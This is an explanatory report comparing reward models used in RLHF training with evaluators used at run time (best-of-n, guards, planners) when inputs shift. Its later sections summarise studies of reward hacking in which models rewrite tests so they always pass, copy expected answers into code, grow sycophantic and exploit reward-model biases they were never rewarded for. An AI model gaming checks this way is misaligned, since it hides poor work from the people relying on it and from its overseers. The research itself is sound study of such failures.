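# Evaluators in training and at run time: which fails worse on unfamiliar inputs

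## What a training-time evaluator and a run-time evaluator do

An evaluator is a model or program that scores or classifies another model's outputs. Researchers call the model that produces those answers or actions the policy. Developers need evaluators because they can rarely write down what they want from an answer in a form that a computer can check. But they can collect examples of people choosing between two answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives any answer to any question a numerical score, which developers use as an approximation of the answer's true quality, meaning how well it matches what they want.

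A training-time evaluator produces scores used to change a policy's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. It is absent when people later use the policy. A run-time evaluator scores outputs while the system is in use, without changing the weights. The system uses these scores to choose outputs, block them or pass them to a person. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, makes the same distinction. It says rewards can act during training, while the model generates an answer, or afterwards when the system revises one, but only training changes the weights.

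### A reward model that overrates confident citations

In a hypothetical example, developers want an assistant to answer questions correctly, cite web pages that support its answers, and claim no more certainty than the evidence allows. Their reward model's one flaw is that it scores an answer too highly when the answer has many citations and sounds confident, whether or not the cited pages support its claims.

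The assistant is invented, but similar flaws have been found in practice. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers from AI systems that can search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.273) as citations that supported the claim (0.285). These are correlations, but a reward model trained on such votes could easily learn to reward citations whether or not they support the claim. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models tend to favour responses with a high confidence score appended. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites later work in which reward models could penalise hedged correct answers relative to confident wrong ones.

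Other labellers might not pass on the part of the flaw that involves citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who had access to the sources. These researchers preferred more varied sources but fewer citations overall. One AI judge in the study, trained specifically as a reward model, penalised extra citations more heavily than the researchers did. The example therefore assumes a reward model trained on votes like those in Search Arena.

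### The reward model in training

The usual way to train a policy against a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the steps for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained a language model to imitate answers written by people, which gave them a reasonable starting model.

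Next came the preference data. Labellers saw several outputs for the same prompt and ranked them, over a set of about 33,000 prompts. The developers then fitted a reward model to the rankings. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a test suite for reward models, give the standard form. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, then the predicted probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

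P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)]

Fitting adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices that labellers made. That probability depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that about 73% of labellers will choose the higher-scored answer. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so if labellers often picked the answer with impressive references, scoring references higher improves the fit. The reward model then acquires its flaw by doing the task its developers set well.

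The last step is reinforcement learning. For a fresh set of prompts, about 31,000 in InstructGPT and none with human labels, the policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the weights so that answers which score better than expected become more probable. The quantity it tries to raise is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

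r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drift. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 2.3β points. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) included such a penalty to limit over-optimisation in *WebGPT*, a system from OpenAI that browses the web and answers with references. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used one in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* to stop their policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whatever the direction, so it penalises a drift towards well-supported answers as much as an equally large drift towards decorated ones.

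In the example, the assistant's early answers that cite sources score higher than those that don't, so the policy cites more. At first this may be a real improvement, since readers gain pages they can check. But sooner or later the policy produces an answer with a loosely related reference and a very confident tone. That answer also scores well, and training makes more like it. This is an exploit, meaning an output or habit that earns a high score without the quality the score is supposed to measure. Nakano and colleagues said their own procedure gave models an incentive to cherry-pick references that labellers would find convincing.

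Over-optimisation means pushing a score so far that true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reinforcement learning can produce it, but so can choosing among finished answers by their scores, as a run-time evaluator may do.

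When training ends, the developers remove the reward model. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy after PPO. The assistant then writes its answers without any score. Its habit of citing confidently remains in the weights and can appear in reply to any prompt, including kinds that the reward model never scored.

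### The same reward model at run time

Suppose the developers instead stop before reinforcement learning. They keep the starting model as their policy and install the reward model beside it.

The simplest arrangement is best-of-n. The policy writes n answers to the user's question, the reward model scores each one, and the system delivers the one with the highest score. Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 and 64 answers. The score doesn't change the policy, which starts from the same weights at the next question. Given 16 answers, the flawed reward model will pick the most confidently embellished one, but it can't add a misleading citation that none of them contains.

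Best-of-n also shifts the system's answers away from those of the starting model, without changing the model's weights. Gao and colleagues calculate the size of this shift as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 drafts and 3.2 for 64. This is on the same scale as the logarithm in the training penalty, averaged over the policy's answers. Developers know the size of the shift once they choose n, whereas in training it depends on β, how long they train and what the policy learns.

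At run time, a guard classifier reads a prompt or an answer, and its score decides whether the text goes through. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names Llama Guard and WildGuard as safety filters used this way in chat applications. Such filters usually look for harmful content, but a reward model with a threshold can also serve as a gate. Menick and colleagues built one into GopherCite, a DeepMind system that supports its answers with quotations. If the best answer scored below a fixed threshold, the system returned "I don't know". This is abstention, which means declining to decide and falling back on a safe default or a person. If the flawed reward model is used as the gate, it can pass a wrong answer with confident references or replace a correct answer in cautious language with "I don't know".

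A verifier ranks candidate solutions, typically in mathematics or programming, where developers can label training examples as right or wrong. The system submits the solution with the best score, as in best-of-n, but the score estimates correctness, whereas a reward model's score estimates what people prefer. A verifier for the citation assistant would estimate whether each page supports the claim attached to it, which is closer to what the developers want. It would still overrate confident citations if confidence and good support mostly occurred together in its training examples.

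The fourth kind, a value function, scores a partial answer by estimating the reward that the policy's finished answer will earn. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) gives a special case in which a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the value of a partial answer is the probability that it will lead to a right final answer. A planner, a search procedure that looks several steps ahead, uses these estimates to decide which step to take next.

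Liu and colleagues show how this works for text. Before each new token (a word or piece of a word), their system builds a tree of possible continuations. It selects a promising branch, extends it, scores the new position with the value function and uses that score to update the earlier positions on the branch. After many rounds, it chooses the next token according to how often the search visited each option. In one test, the task was to continue a gloomy sentence in a positive way: "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." With the policy alone, the most likely next word was "bad", but after the search "person" ranked first.

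In this arrangement, the score determines which answers the system develops. Best-of-n can only choose among drafts that the policy has completed on its own, while a planner can build, token by token, an answer that the policy would rarely have written. If the value function predicts the flawed reward, it gives a high score to an opening such as "According to a landmark study", and the planner builds towards a citation before it has a source. Developers may not need a separate model for the value function. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a reward model to output the expected final score at every token, so one model can fill both roles, and any flaw it has affects both.

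The two placements also use compute differently. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) points out that RLHF uses compute on a large reward model only once, and this is spread over later use of the trained policy, while in guided search the compute grows with the number of completions explored. A comment on *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, a post by the research company Conjecture on the forum LessWrong, describes the same contrast as a difference in when the search for good answers happens. RLHF searches in advance, so one generation is enough when a user asks a question, while best-of-n with the same reward model skips the training and searches again for every question.

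Developers often deploy the two together, so comparing them requires separating them. Nakano and colleagues used the same reward model for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n. Menick and colleagues used theirs to train the policy, rank answers and decide when to abstain. Many chat products put guard classifiers around a policy already trained with RLHF.

### The same change in inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to build a model and the inputs it receives later. It is hard to avoid because preference data come from a limited set of sources. In WebGPT, 98% of the comparisons concerned questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Suppose the citation assistant's reward model was trained on similar data, and nurses then start asking the assistant about drug interactions. This change in the prompts is called prompt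 shift. The answers may also look unlike any that the labellers compared, which is called response shift.

The trained assistant answers the new questions without an evaluator, and the exploit it learned on everyday questions can turn up in its advice about medicines. In the run-time system, the policy never learned the exploit, but the reward model has to score drafts on a subject its labellers hardly covered. It may give its highest score to a draft that gives a wrong dose and confidently cites a reference. A system that always delivers the top-scored draft also tends to deliver one whose score is too high (the winner's curse).

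This report compares two systems that start with the same policy and the same imperfect evaluator, and face the same change in inputs. In the first, developers train the policy against the evaluator and then remove the evaluator. In the second, they leave the policy unchanged and use the evaluator to select, block or steer outputs at run time. In which system does the true quality of what users receive fall further, and in which can developers more easily see and undo the harm?

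In a fair test, both systems should optimize the evaluator's score about equally hard, since a lightly trained policy and a best-of-1,000 system differ in much more than when the evaluator is used. True quality should be measured independently of the evaluator, because the accuracy of its scores is in question. The count of harms should also include good answers that a gate withholds, which are easy to miss because the user never sees them.

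## Which inputs each evaluator is asked to judge

A reward model scores a prompt and a response together, so either one can be unfamiliar to it. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt shift and response shift separately. In a response shift, as the paper defines it, the source of the prompts stays the same, so only the responses are unfamiliar.

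Their experiments test both kinds of shift. For prompt shift, they trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles that the same labellers had judged. For response shift, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers that have been compared with each other, and generated new answers with a different model, LLaMA3-8B. For the citation assistant, the nurses' questions are a prompt shift, and an everyday question answered with twelve references is a response shift if the labellers never saw an answer with more than three.

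*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, further divides prompt shift into harder or differently worded questions within one subject and questions from another subject. It illustrates response shift with a difference in style between Llama models, which tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, and Qwen models, which write longer answers. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), translating the responses lowered a reward model's accuracy more than translating the prompts did.

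### Where the prompts and responses come from

Developers collect preferences on one set of prompts and often run reinforcement learning on another. Users then supply a third set, the deployment prompts. The responses can also come from three sources. The starting policy, π₀, produces the first drafts. Reinforcement learning turns π₀ into the trained policy, π_T. The selected policy, π_n, is the best-of-n system treated as a single policy.

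| Stage | Prompts | Responses that the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the evaluator | Preference-data prompts | Usually those of the starting policy |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement-learning prompts | Those of a policy drifting from π₀ to π_T |
| Trained policy in use | Deployment prompts | None |
| Best-of-n in use | Deployment prompts | n drafts from the starting policy |

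During reinforcement learning, developers choose the prompts, so they can keep them similar to those in the preference data. They have less control over the responses, because training is meant to change them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training responses and on the optimised policy's responses.

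Best-of-n has the opposite problem, because its drafts come from the policy that wrote the comparison data but users choose the prompts. So a training-time evaluator mainly faces response shift and a run-time evaluator mainly faces prompt shift. Both can face both kinds of shift, though, since a new subject also brings new kinds of answer, and a planner can build responses that the starting policy would rarely write.

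### The loss in each placement

Let q(x, y) be the true quality of response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) the evaluator's score, as before. Q_dep(π) is the average true quality of policy π's responses to deployment prompts, and Q_RL(π) is the same average for reinforcement-learning prompts. To judge both placements by the same standard, let π* be the policy developers could have obtained if they had been able to optimise q itself.

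The loss from training against the evaluator is then

Q_dep(π*) − Q_dep(π_T) = scoring loss + carry-over loss

where

scoring loss = Q_RL(π*) − Q_RL(π_T)

carry-over loss = [Q_dep(π*) − Q_dep(π_T)] − [Q_RL(π*) − Q_RL(π_T)]

Scoring loss is the trained assistant's shortfall relative to π* on training prompts, which arises when the evaluator rewards the wrong responses as the policy drifts. Carry-over loss is the change in that shortfall between training and deployment prompts. Suppose 95% of π*'s answers to training prompts are well supported, against 85% of the trained assistant's, so the scoring loss is 10 points. If π* scores 90% on deployment prompts and the assistant scores 70%, the total loss is 20 points and the carry-over loss is 10. If the assistant instead scores 85% on deployment prompts, the total loss is only 5 points and the carry-over loss is minus 5, because the exploit appears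 less often there.

The loss from run-time selection is simply

Q_dep(π*) − Q_dep(π_n)

It has one link, since the evaluator scores responses to the same prompts that users send. To see how its errors matter, take one prompt and let e(y) = r(x, y) − q(x, y), the amount by which the evaluator overrates response y. If the system delivers y although y′ was truly the best draft, then y must have scored at least as high as y′, and it follows that

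q(x, y′) − q(x, y) ≤ e(y) − e(y′)

A well-supported draft of quality 8 might score 7, and a decorated draft of quality 5 might score 7.5. Choosing the higher score then loses the user 3 points of quality. This loss is within the difference between the decorated draft's error and the well-supported draft's error, 2.5 − (−1) = 3.5. An error that raises every draft's score equally does no harm, because it doesn't change which draft is chosen.

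None of the drafts may be good, however, and this also adds to the loss. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine the two problems in a bound for a single prompt. Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough, the loss is at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²)

R is the highest possible quality, and ε² is the evaluator's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses to that prompt. C measures coverage and is large when the starting policy rarely writes the answers that π* would give. More drafts shrink the coverage term but enlarge the error term. With ε = 0.05, the error term is 0.1 for 4 drafts and 0.2 for 16. If ε rises to 0.2 on a novel prompt, the error term rises to 0.4 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss grows at this rate, so the error term isn't just an artefact of a loose bound.

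*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) disputes how much this counts against best-of-n. It argues that mean squared error is the wrong measure of a reward model, and that the goal is usually a high win rate, or how often a judge prefers the system's answer to a reference answer. It proves that best-of-n is optimal under those definitions. The size of the run-time loss therefore depends partly on what developers count as true quality.

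### Why one link can cost more than two

A run-time evaluator has to judge the unfamiliar prompts where it is least reliable, and its errors there directly affect which answer is chosen. A training-time evaluator scores only prompts that developers picked, where it may be fairly accurate. If the policy learns a sound habit on those prompts and keeps it on new ones, the combined loss from the evaluator's errors in training and the policy's imperfect generalization can be smaller than the loss from the evaluator's errors at run time.

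*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of how an evaluator can fail after a shift. Its reward is a weighted average of a true part and a spurious part:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

For the citation assistant, s could be the number of references. On everyday questions, answers with more references might tend to be better supported, so r ranks answers well despite the flaw. That may no longer hold for questions about medicines, and optimising r then favours answers with a high s and a low q. In an example from the paper, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

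The formula also applies to a run-time evaluator, where the damage is more direct. When s and q diverge on a nurse's question, best-of-n uses the misleading score to choose the answer. The trained assistant answers without that score, so its answer depends on whether training taught it to cite pages that support its claims or just to cite many pages. Everyday questions may not have distinguished between the two.

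Best-of-n selection also depends on the upper tail of a policy's rewards, while standard training raises the average, as *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) points out. One grossly overrated response in a thousand hardly changes the average, but best-of-n will select it nearly every time it appears among the candidates. Training can lose this advantage if it goes on long enough, because each update makes overrated responses more common.

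### How response shift grows during training

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses how a reward model's accuracy changes as the policy drifts. The prompts come from the same source throughout, so the analysis isolates the effect of changes in the responses.

Developers fit the reward model to comparisons between the starting policy's responses. With unlimited data, this would produce the reward model that best predicts preferences on those responses. After some rounds of reinforcement learning, though, the policy writes different responses, and its next update requires the reward model that best predicts preferences on the new ones, which is generally a different model. More comparisons from the starting policy don't help, because they only bring the reward model closer to the best fit for the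 old responses. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data and training.

The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human preferences exactly. Training such a model is like fitting a straight line to a curve. The line that best fits the left end fits the right end poorly, no matter how many points on the left we measure. A reward model flexible enough to match human preferences everywhere would not have this problem, given enough varied data. Real reward models are unlikely to be that good, so the assumption seems safe.

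The correction they propose needs no new labels. It reweights each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the starting policy to write both responses:

weight = [π(a | x) · π(b | x)] / [π₀(a | x) · π₀(b | x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely to write response a and twice as likely to write b, the comparison counts six times as much. Ackermann and colleagues periodically retrained the reward model with these weights, and each time reset the drift penalty's reference point to the current policy.

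The first test of this was a toy task in which the policy picks a point on a plane. Under standard training, the reward model's accuracy fell as the policy moved, and true reward rose and then declined. With retraining, the policy came close to the best possible result in three rounds.

In the language-model experiments, a larger reward model stood in for human labellers. In summarising Reddit posts, a small model, Pythia 1B, beat the reference summaries 17.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 62.9% after standard PPO and 73.6% after three rounds of the corrected method. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, for example from 66.1% to 69.5% with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Response shift therefore reduced the benefit of training in these experiments but fell far short of eliminating it.

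It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate reward model. In a single-run comparison on the summarisation task, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Moving only the penalty's reference point, while keeping the original reward model, raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the full gain. In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to reduce noise, which brings them much closer to one. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these results, but they are weak evidence of how much harm response shift usually does.

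Later work tries to update the evaluator as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The paper's method gives the reward model information from the policy's internal activations, so that scoring can adapt during training. Developers can use such methods because they can generate the policy's new responses whenever they like, but they can't obtain prompts that users haven't written yet.

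### Searching on the spot and learning a habit

Beren Millidge, the author of *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, distinguishes two ways of finding a good answer. Direct optimisation searches for one when the input arrives. Amortised optimisation learns a mapping from inputs to answers in advance and then applies it, so that the cost of learning is spread over many later uses. For an evaluator r, the two can be written as

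direct: for this prompt x, find the y that maximises r(x, y)

amortised: find the policy that maximises the average of r over the training prompts, then use it on x

Best-of-n is a limited form of direct optimisation, since it searches only n drafts, while a planner searches more widely. RLHF is amortised.

According to Millidge, a direct optimiser with enough compute can do something arbitrarily far from anything it did before, because it picks whatever scores highest in its search. An amortised system's behaviour depends on how its network generalises, and Millidge expects it to stay close to what the system did in training. On this view, a run-time evaluator that misjudges a novel prompt does more damage the harder the system searches, while a trained policy typically fails by repeating behaviour from training where it doesn't fit. Millidge thinks amortised systems are probably much safer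 overall.

Several commenters on the post were less sure. One argued that nobody knows what a network needs to search internally, so an amortised system may learn to do some direct optimisation. Another pointed out that a network trained on enough data will also learn any bad solutions that a search produced and nobody removed. A third doubted that performance on familiar inputs predicts behaviour on unfamiliar ones. These objections weaken the claim that a trained policy is predictable, but it remains true that only the direct optimiser uses the evaluator when it handles a new prompt.

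Variational autoencoders are models that learn to describe data such as images by a short list of hidden numbers. One network, the decoder, determines how well a description fits an image. Another, the encoder, estimates a description in a single step so that the system needn't search for one. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured the loss from using the encoder's estimate instead of optimising the description for each image, which it calls the amortisation gap. This gap made up nearly half of the total loss from imperfect descriptions on simple images of digits, and considerably more than half on small colour photographs.

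*Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (Zhang, Hayes and Barber, 2022) splits the loss on new images into a part from the decoder and a part from the encoder, much like the two links in training. Fitting the encoder directly to the test images removed most of the overfitting, so the encoder, which is the learned shortcut, had caused most of the loss.

That result favours direct search, but it comes from an easier setting, in which the test images came from the same source as the training images. The decoder scored those images' descriptions accurately, so a more thorough search gave better results. On novel prompts, a reward model may give high scores to bad answers, and a more thorough search then finds more of those answers.

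### A break-even example

Suppose 80% of deployment prompts are familiar and 20% are novel. A trained policy gives the exploit answer on 10% of familiar prompts and on an unknown share g of novel ones. Its overall failure rate is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × g = 0.08 + 0.2g

For run-time selection, suppose each draft from the starting policy independently has a 20% chance of being an exploit. Suppose also that the evaluator ranks exploits above good answers on 10% of familiar prompts and 50% of novel prompts, and ranks them correctly on the rest.

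With best-of-4, there are two ways to fail. On a prompt where the evaluator prefers exploits, the system fails if at least one of the four drafts is an exploit, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.5904. On a prompt where it ranks correctly, the system fails only if all four drafts are exploits, which has probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The failure rates are therefore

familiar prompts: 0.1 × 0.5904 + 0.9 × 0.0016 = 0.0605

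novel prompts: 0.5 × 0.5904 + 0.5 × 0.0016 = 0.2960

all prompts: 0.8 × 0.0605 + 0.2 × 0.2960 = 0.1076

Setting 0.08 + 0.2g equal to 0.1076 gives g = 0.138. The trained policy fails less often than best-of-4 only if it gives the exploit answer on fewer than about 14% of novel prompts. The same calculation for other numbers of drafts gives:

| Drafts | Failures, familiar | Failures, novel | Failures, all | Training is better if g is below |
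|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 60% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 20.0% | 9.8% | 9% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 7% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 29.6% | 10.8% | 14% |
| 16 | 9.7% | 48.6% | 17.5% | 47% |
| No limit | 10.0% | 50.0% | 18.0% | 50% |

Selection works best here with three drafts. On novel prompts, using more than two drafts is worse than using no evaluator. Developers couldn't discover this from the scores, because the top score never falls when they add a draft. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports the same difficulty with real data, using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. For three models, the reward model's scores did not indicate the best number of drafts.

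The number of drafts changes the break-even point more than anything else in the table, so a fair comparison depends on choosing it well. On familiar prompts, best-of-n's failure rate approaches 10%, the trained policy's rate, as n grows. Best-of-16, at 9.7%, is therefore closer than best-of-4 to optimising the score as hard as training did. But developers who can measure true quality would choose three drafts, which sets a much harder standard for the trained policy.

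The evaluator's error rate on novel prompts matters almost as much. If it prefers exploits on 30% of them instead of 50%, the break-even value of g falls to 2% for best-of-4 and 28% for best-of-16. The break-even value also depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of familiar and novel prompts, it rises to about 26% for best-of-4. If fewer than about 12% of prompts are novel, best-of-4 does better whatever the value of g, because its advantage on familiar prompts outweighs any loss on novel ones.

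The least realistic assumption is probably that the drafts are independent. A model that misunderstands a question is likely to misunderstand it in every draft. In the extreme case, every draft is an exploit on a fifth of prompts and no draft is on the rest. Selection then leaves the failure rate at 20% for any n, and training is better whenever g is below 60%. The example also treats all failures as equally bad and doesn't let the run-time system abstain.

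The remaining unknown is g. If training on familiar prompts leaves the policy's behaviour on novel ones unchanged, g stays at the starting policy's 20%, and the trained policy fails on 12% of all prompts, which is worse than best-of-4 but better than best-of-16. If the improvement on familiar prompts carries over in full, g is 10% and the trained policy beats both. But if the policy has learned to give whatever answer the evaluator would score highest, g is 50% and the policy does worse than both.

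## How exploits learned in training carry over to new situations

The break-even example did not specify g, the share of novel prompts on which a trained policy gives the exploit answer. The case against using an evaluator in training is that nothing in the training determines g. This argument rests on four premises.

1. The evaluator scores the policy's outputs on training prompts only.
2. Training leaves the policy with general habits, since it changes weights that affect every answer.
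3. Several habits can earn the same scores on the training prompts and still differ on other prompts.
4. Once the policy is in use, no evaluator rejects what the wrong habit produces.

If all four are true, a model with good training scores could behave in almost any way on a new kind of prompt. A nurse's question about drug interactions may be the first to show whether the citation assistant learned to support its claims or just to cite many pages.

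An early demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ran past it to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of the right output for the wrong reason. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation, where a policy stays competent on new inputs but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded.

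The reward in CoinRun was accurate because the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. The scoring loss on the training levels was close to zero, so nearly all of the failure was carry-over loss. Even an accurate evaluator doesn't protect a policy from carry-over loss. A flawed evaluator does more harm, because some of the habits it rewards are already bad on the training prompts.

### Several habits with the same score

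Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a policy as a weighted mixture of habits:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x)

Each π_i is one consistent way of responding to every kind of prompt, and w_i is the probability that the policy follows it. Suppose that w_i is proportional to exp(η_i) and that reinforcement learning changes only the numbers η_i. Following the gradient of the average score then gives

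rate of change of η_i = w_i · (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the average score that habit i earns on the training prompts and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results about this process. Habits that score below the best one die out. Among habits that tie for the best score, those with a larger weight at the start pull further ahead.

For the citation assistant, suppose that checking sources and piling up citations both earn a score of 8, while all other habits earn 6. If the starting policy checks sources 20% of the time and piles up citations 40% of the time, the average score r̄ is 7.2. η then grows at a rate of 0.16 for checking sources and 0.32 for piling up citations. The evaluator scores the two habits equally, so the starting policy's tendencies determine which grows faster. This can also help the developers, because a starting policy that already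 tends to check its sources will do so even more after training.

To produce the effect in a real language model, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on two invented habits called Alice and Bob. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question preceded by the label A or B. The Alice habit was to answer correctly under label A and refuse under label B, and the Bob habit was the reverse. After fine-tuning on 1,500 examples, the model followed each habit about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A, and rewarded correct answers.

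After training under label A alone, accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model still had the knowledge it needed. Training under label B alone produced the reverse pattern. Accuracy under the untrained label also fell to zero in Llama, Qwen and larger Gemma models. When two different sets of questions replaced the labels, accuracy on the untrained set fell to zero as well.

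A larger version had six labels and 20 habits, each a habit of answering under three labels and refusing under the other three. Training under labels A, D and F selected the one habit of answering under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E.

In another version, the labels were years, and each habit was to answer questions up to a cutoff year and refuse later ones. Training on 2025 questions moved the model to the 2025 cutoff, and further training on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Developers who retrain regularly on recent prompts could therefore fix each failure after it appears and still see a new one on later prompts.

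Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these habits into the models, and every habit failed under at least one label, so training could only select among flawed habits. The experiments show that a model's training score can rise while its performance collapses elsewhere, but they don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary training.

### From one exploit to a general habit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an exploit that a policy learns on one task carries over to others. It uses a number game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, rewritten as a programming task with two files. One file contains the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the test that checks the answer. The policy can edit both files, and its training reward is 1 whenever the test passes. It can earn that reward by solving the problem,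 by changing the target to something easier, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check, which training never uses, measures true quality by comparing the answer with the original problem.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. All the solutions passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. Some models that had not cheated before began to cheat within 100 training steps. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of problems.

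Khalifa and colleagues next gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark. The models could see at most three of the tests for each problem. Another AI model flagged solutions that simply contained the answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share flagged rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after training on the number game. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning.

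Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in the number game by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval it copied expected answers into its solution. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the score. The AI monitor agreed only moderately to substantially with human labellers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling noise is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise.

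The effect of penalising cheating during training also carried over, as one would expect if reinforcement learning generalises good behaviour as well as bad. Khalifa and colleagues lowered the reward for a cheating solution from 1 to 1 − p, with p at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raising the penalty reduced cheating from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode, which has harder programming problems. The 15% rate on HumanEval was still five times the original model's rate.

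Exploits can also spread between tasks that have much less in common. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find exploits in a fixed reward model in three settings: programming, answer length, and sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Training on programming exploits alone raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy also raised cheating in programming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

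Ordinary PPO in the sycophancy setting raised the sycophancy rate to about 72%, so the programming exploits alone produced roughly three-fifths of that increase. But Beigi and colleagues deliberately trained their policy as an attacker, with extra reward for fooling a second model that was learning to detect exploits. This may have taught it a more general kind of deception than ordinary training would. The result is therefore better evidence that exploits can spread across subjects than of how far they usually spread.

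Learning to use low-harm exploits can also make a model more likely to succeed at harmful ones. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks that vary in how much harm an exploit would do and in whether anyone is overseeing the model. Fine-tuning a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm made it much more successful at cheating on tasks where the harm was serious. Because the model was trained on examples of cheating instead of an evaluator's scores, the result shows how cheating can spread once a policy has learned it, but doesn't show how a policy would learn it in the first place.

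In a 2025 study of hidden objectives, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned to exploit some of a reward model's biases would exploit others. They trained a model on documents they had written about 52 invented biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to act on 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, though it had read about them and didn't discover them by itself. It seems to have learned to do whatever it believes reward models like, even when it had never been rewarded for doing so.

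### Wider misbehaviour after production-like training

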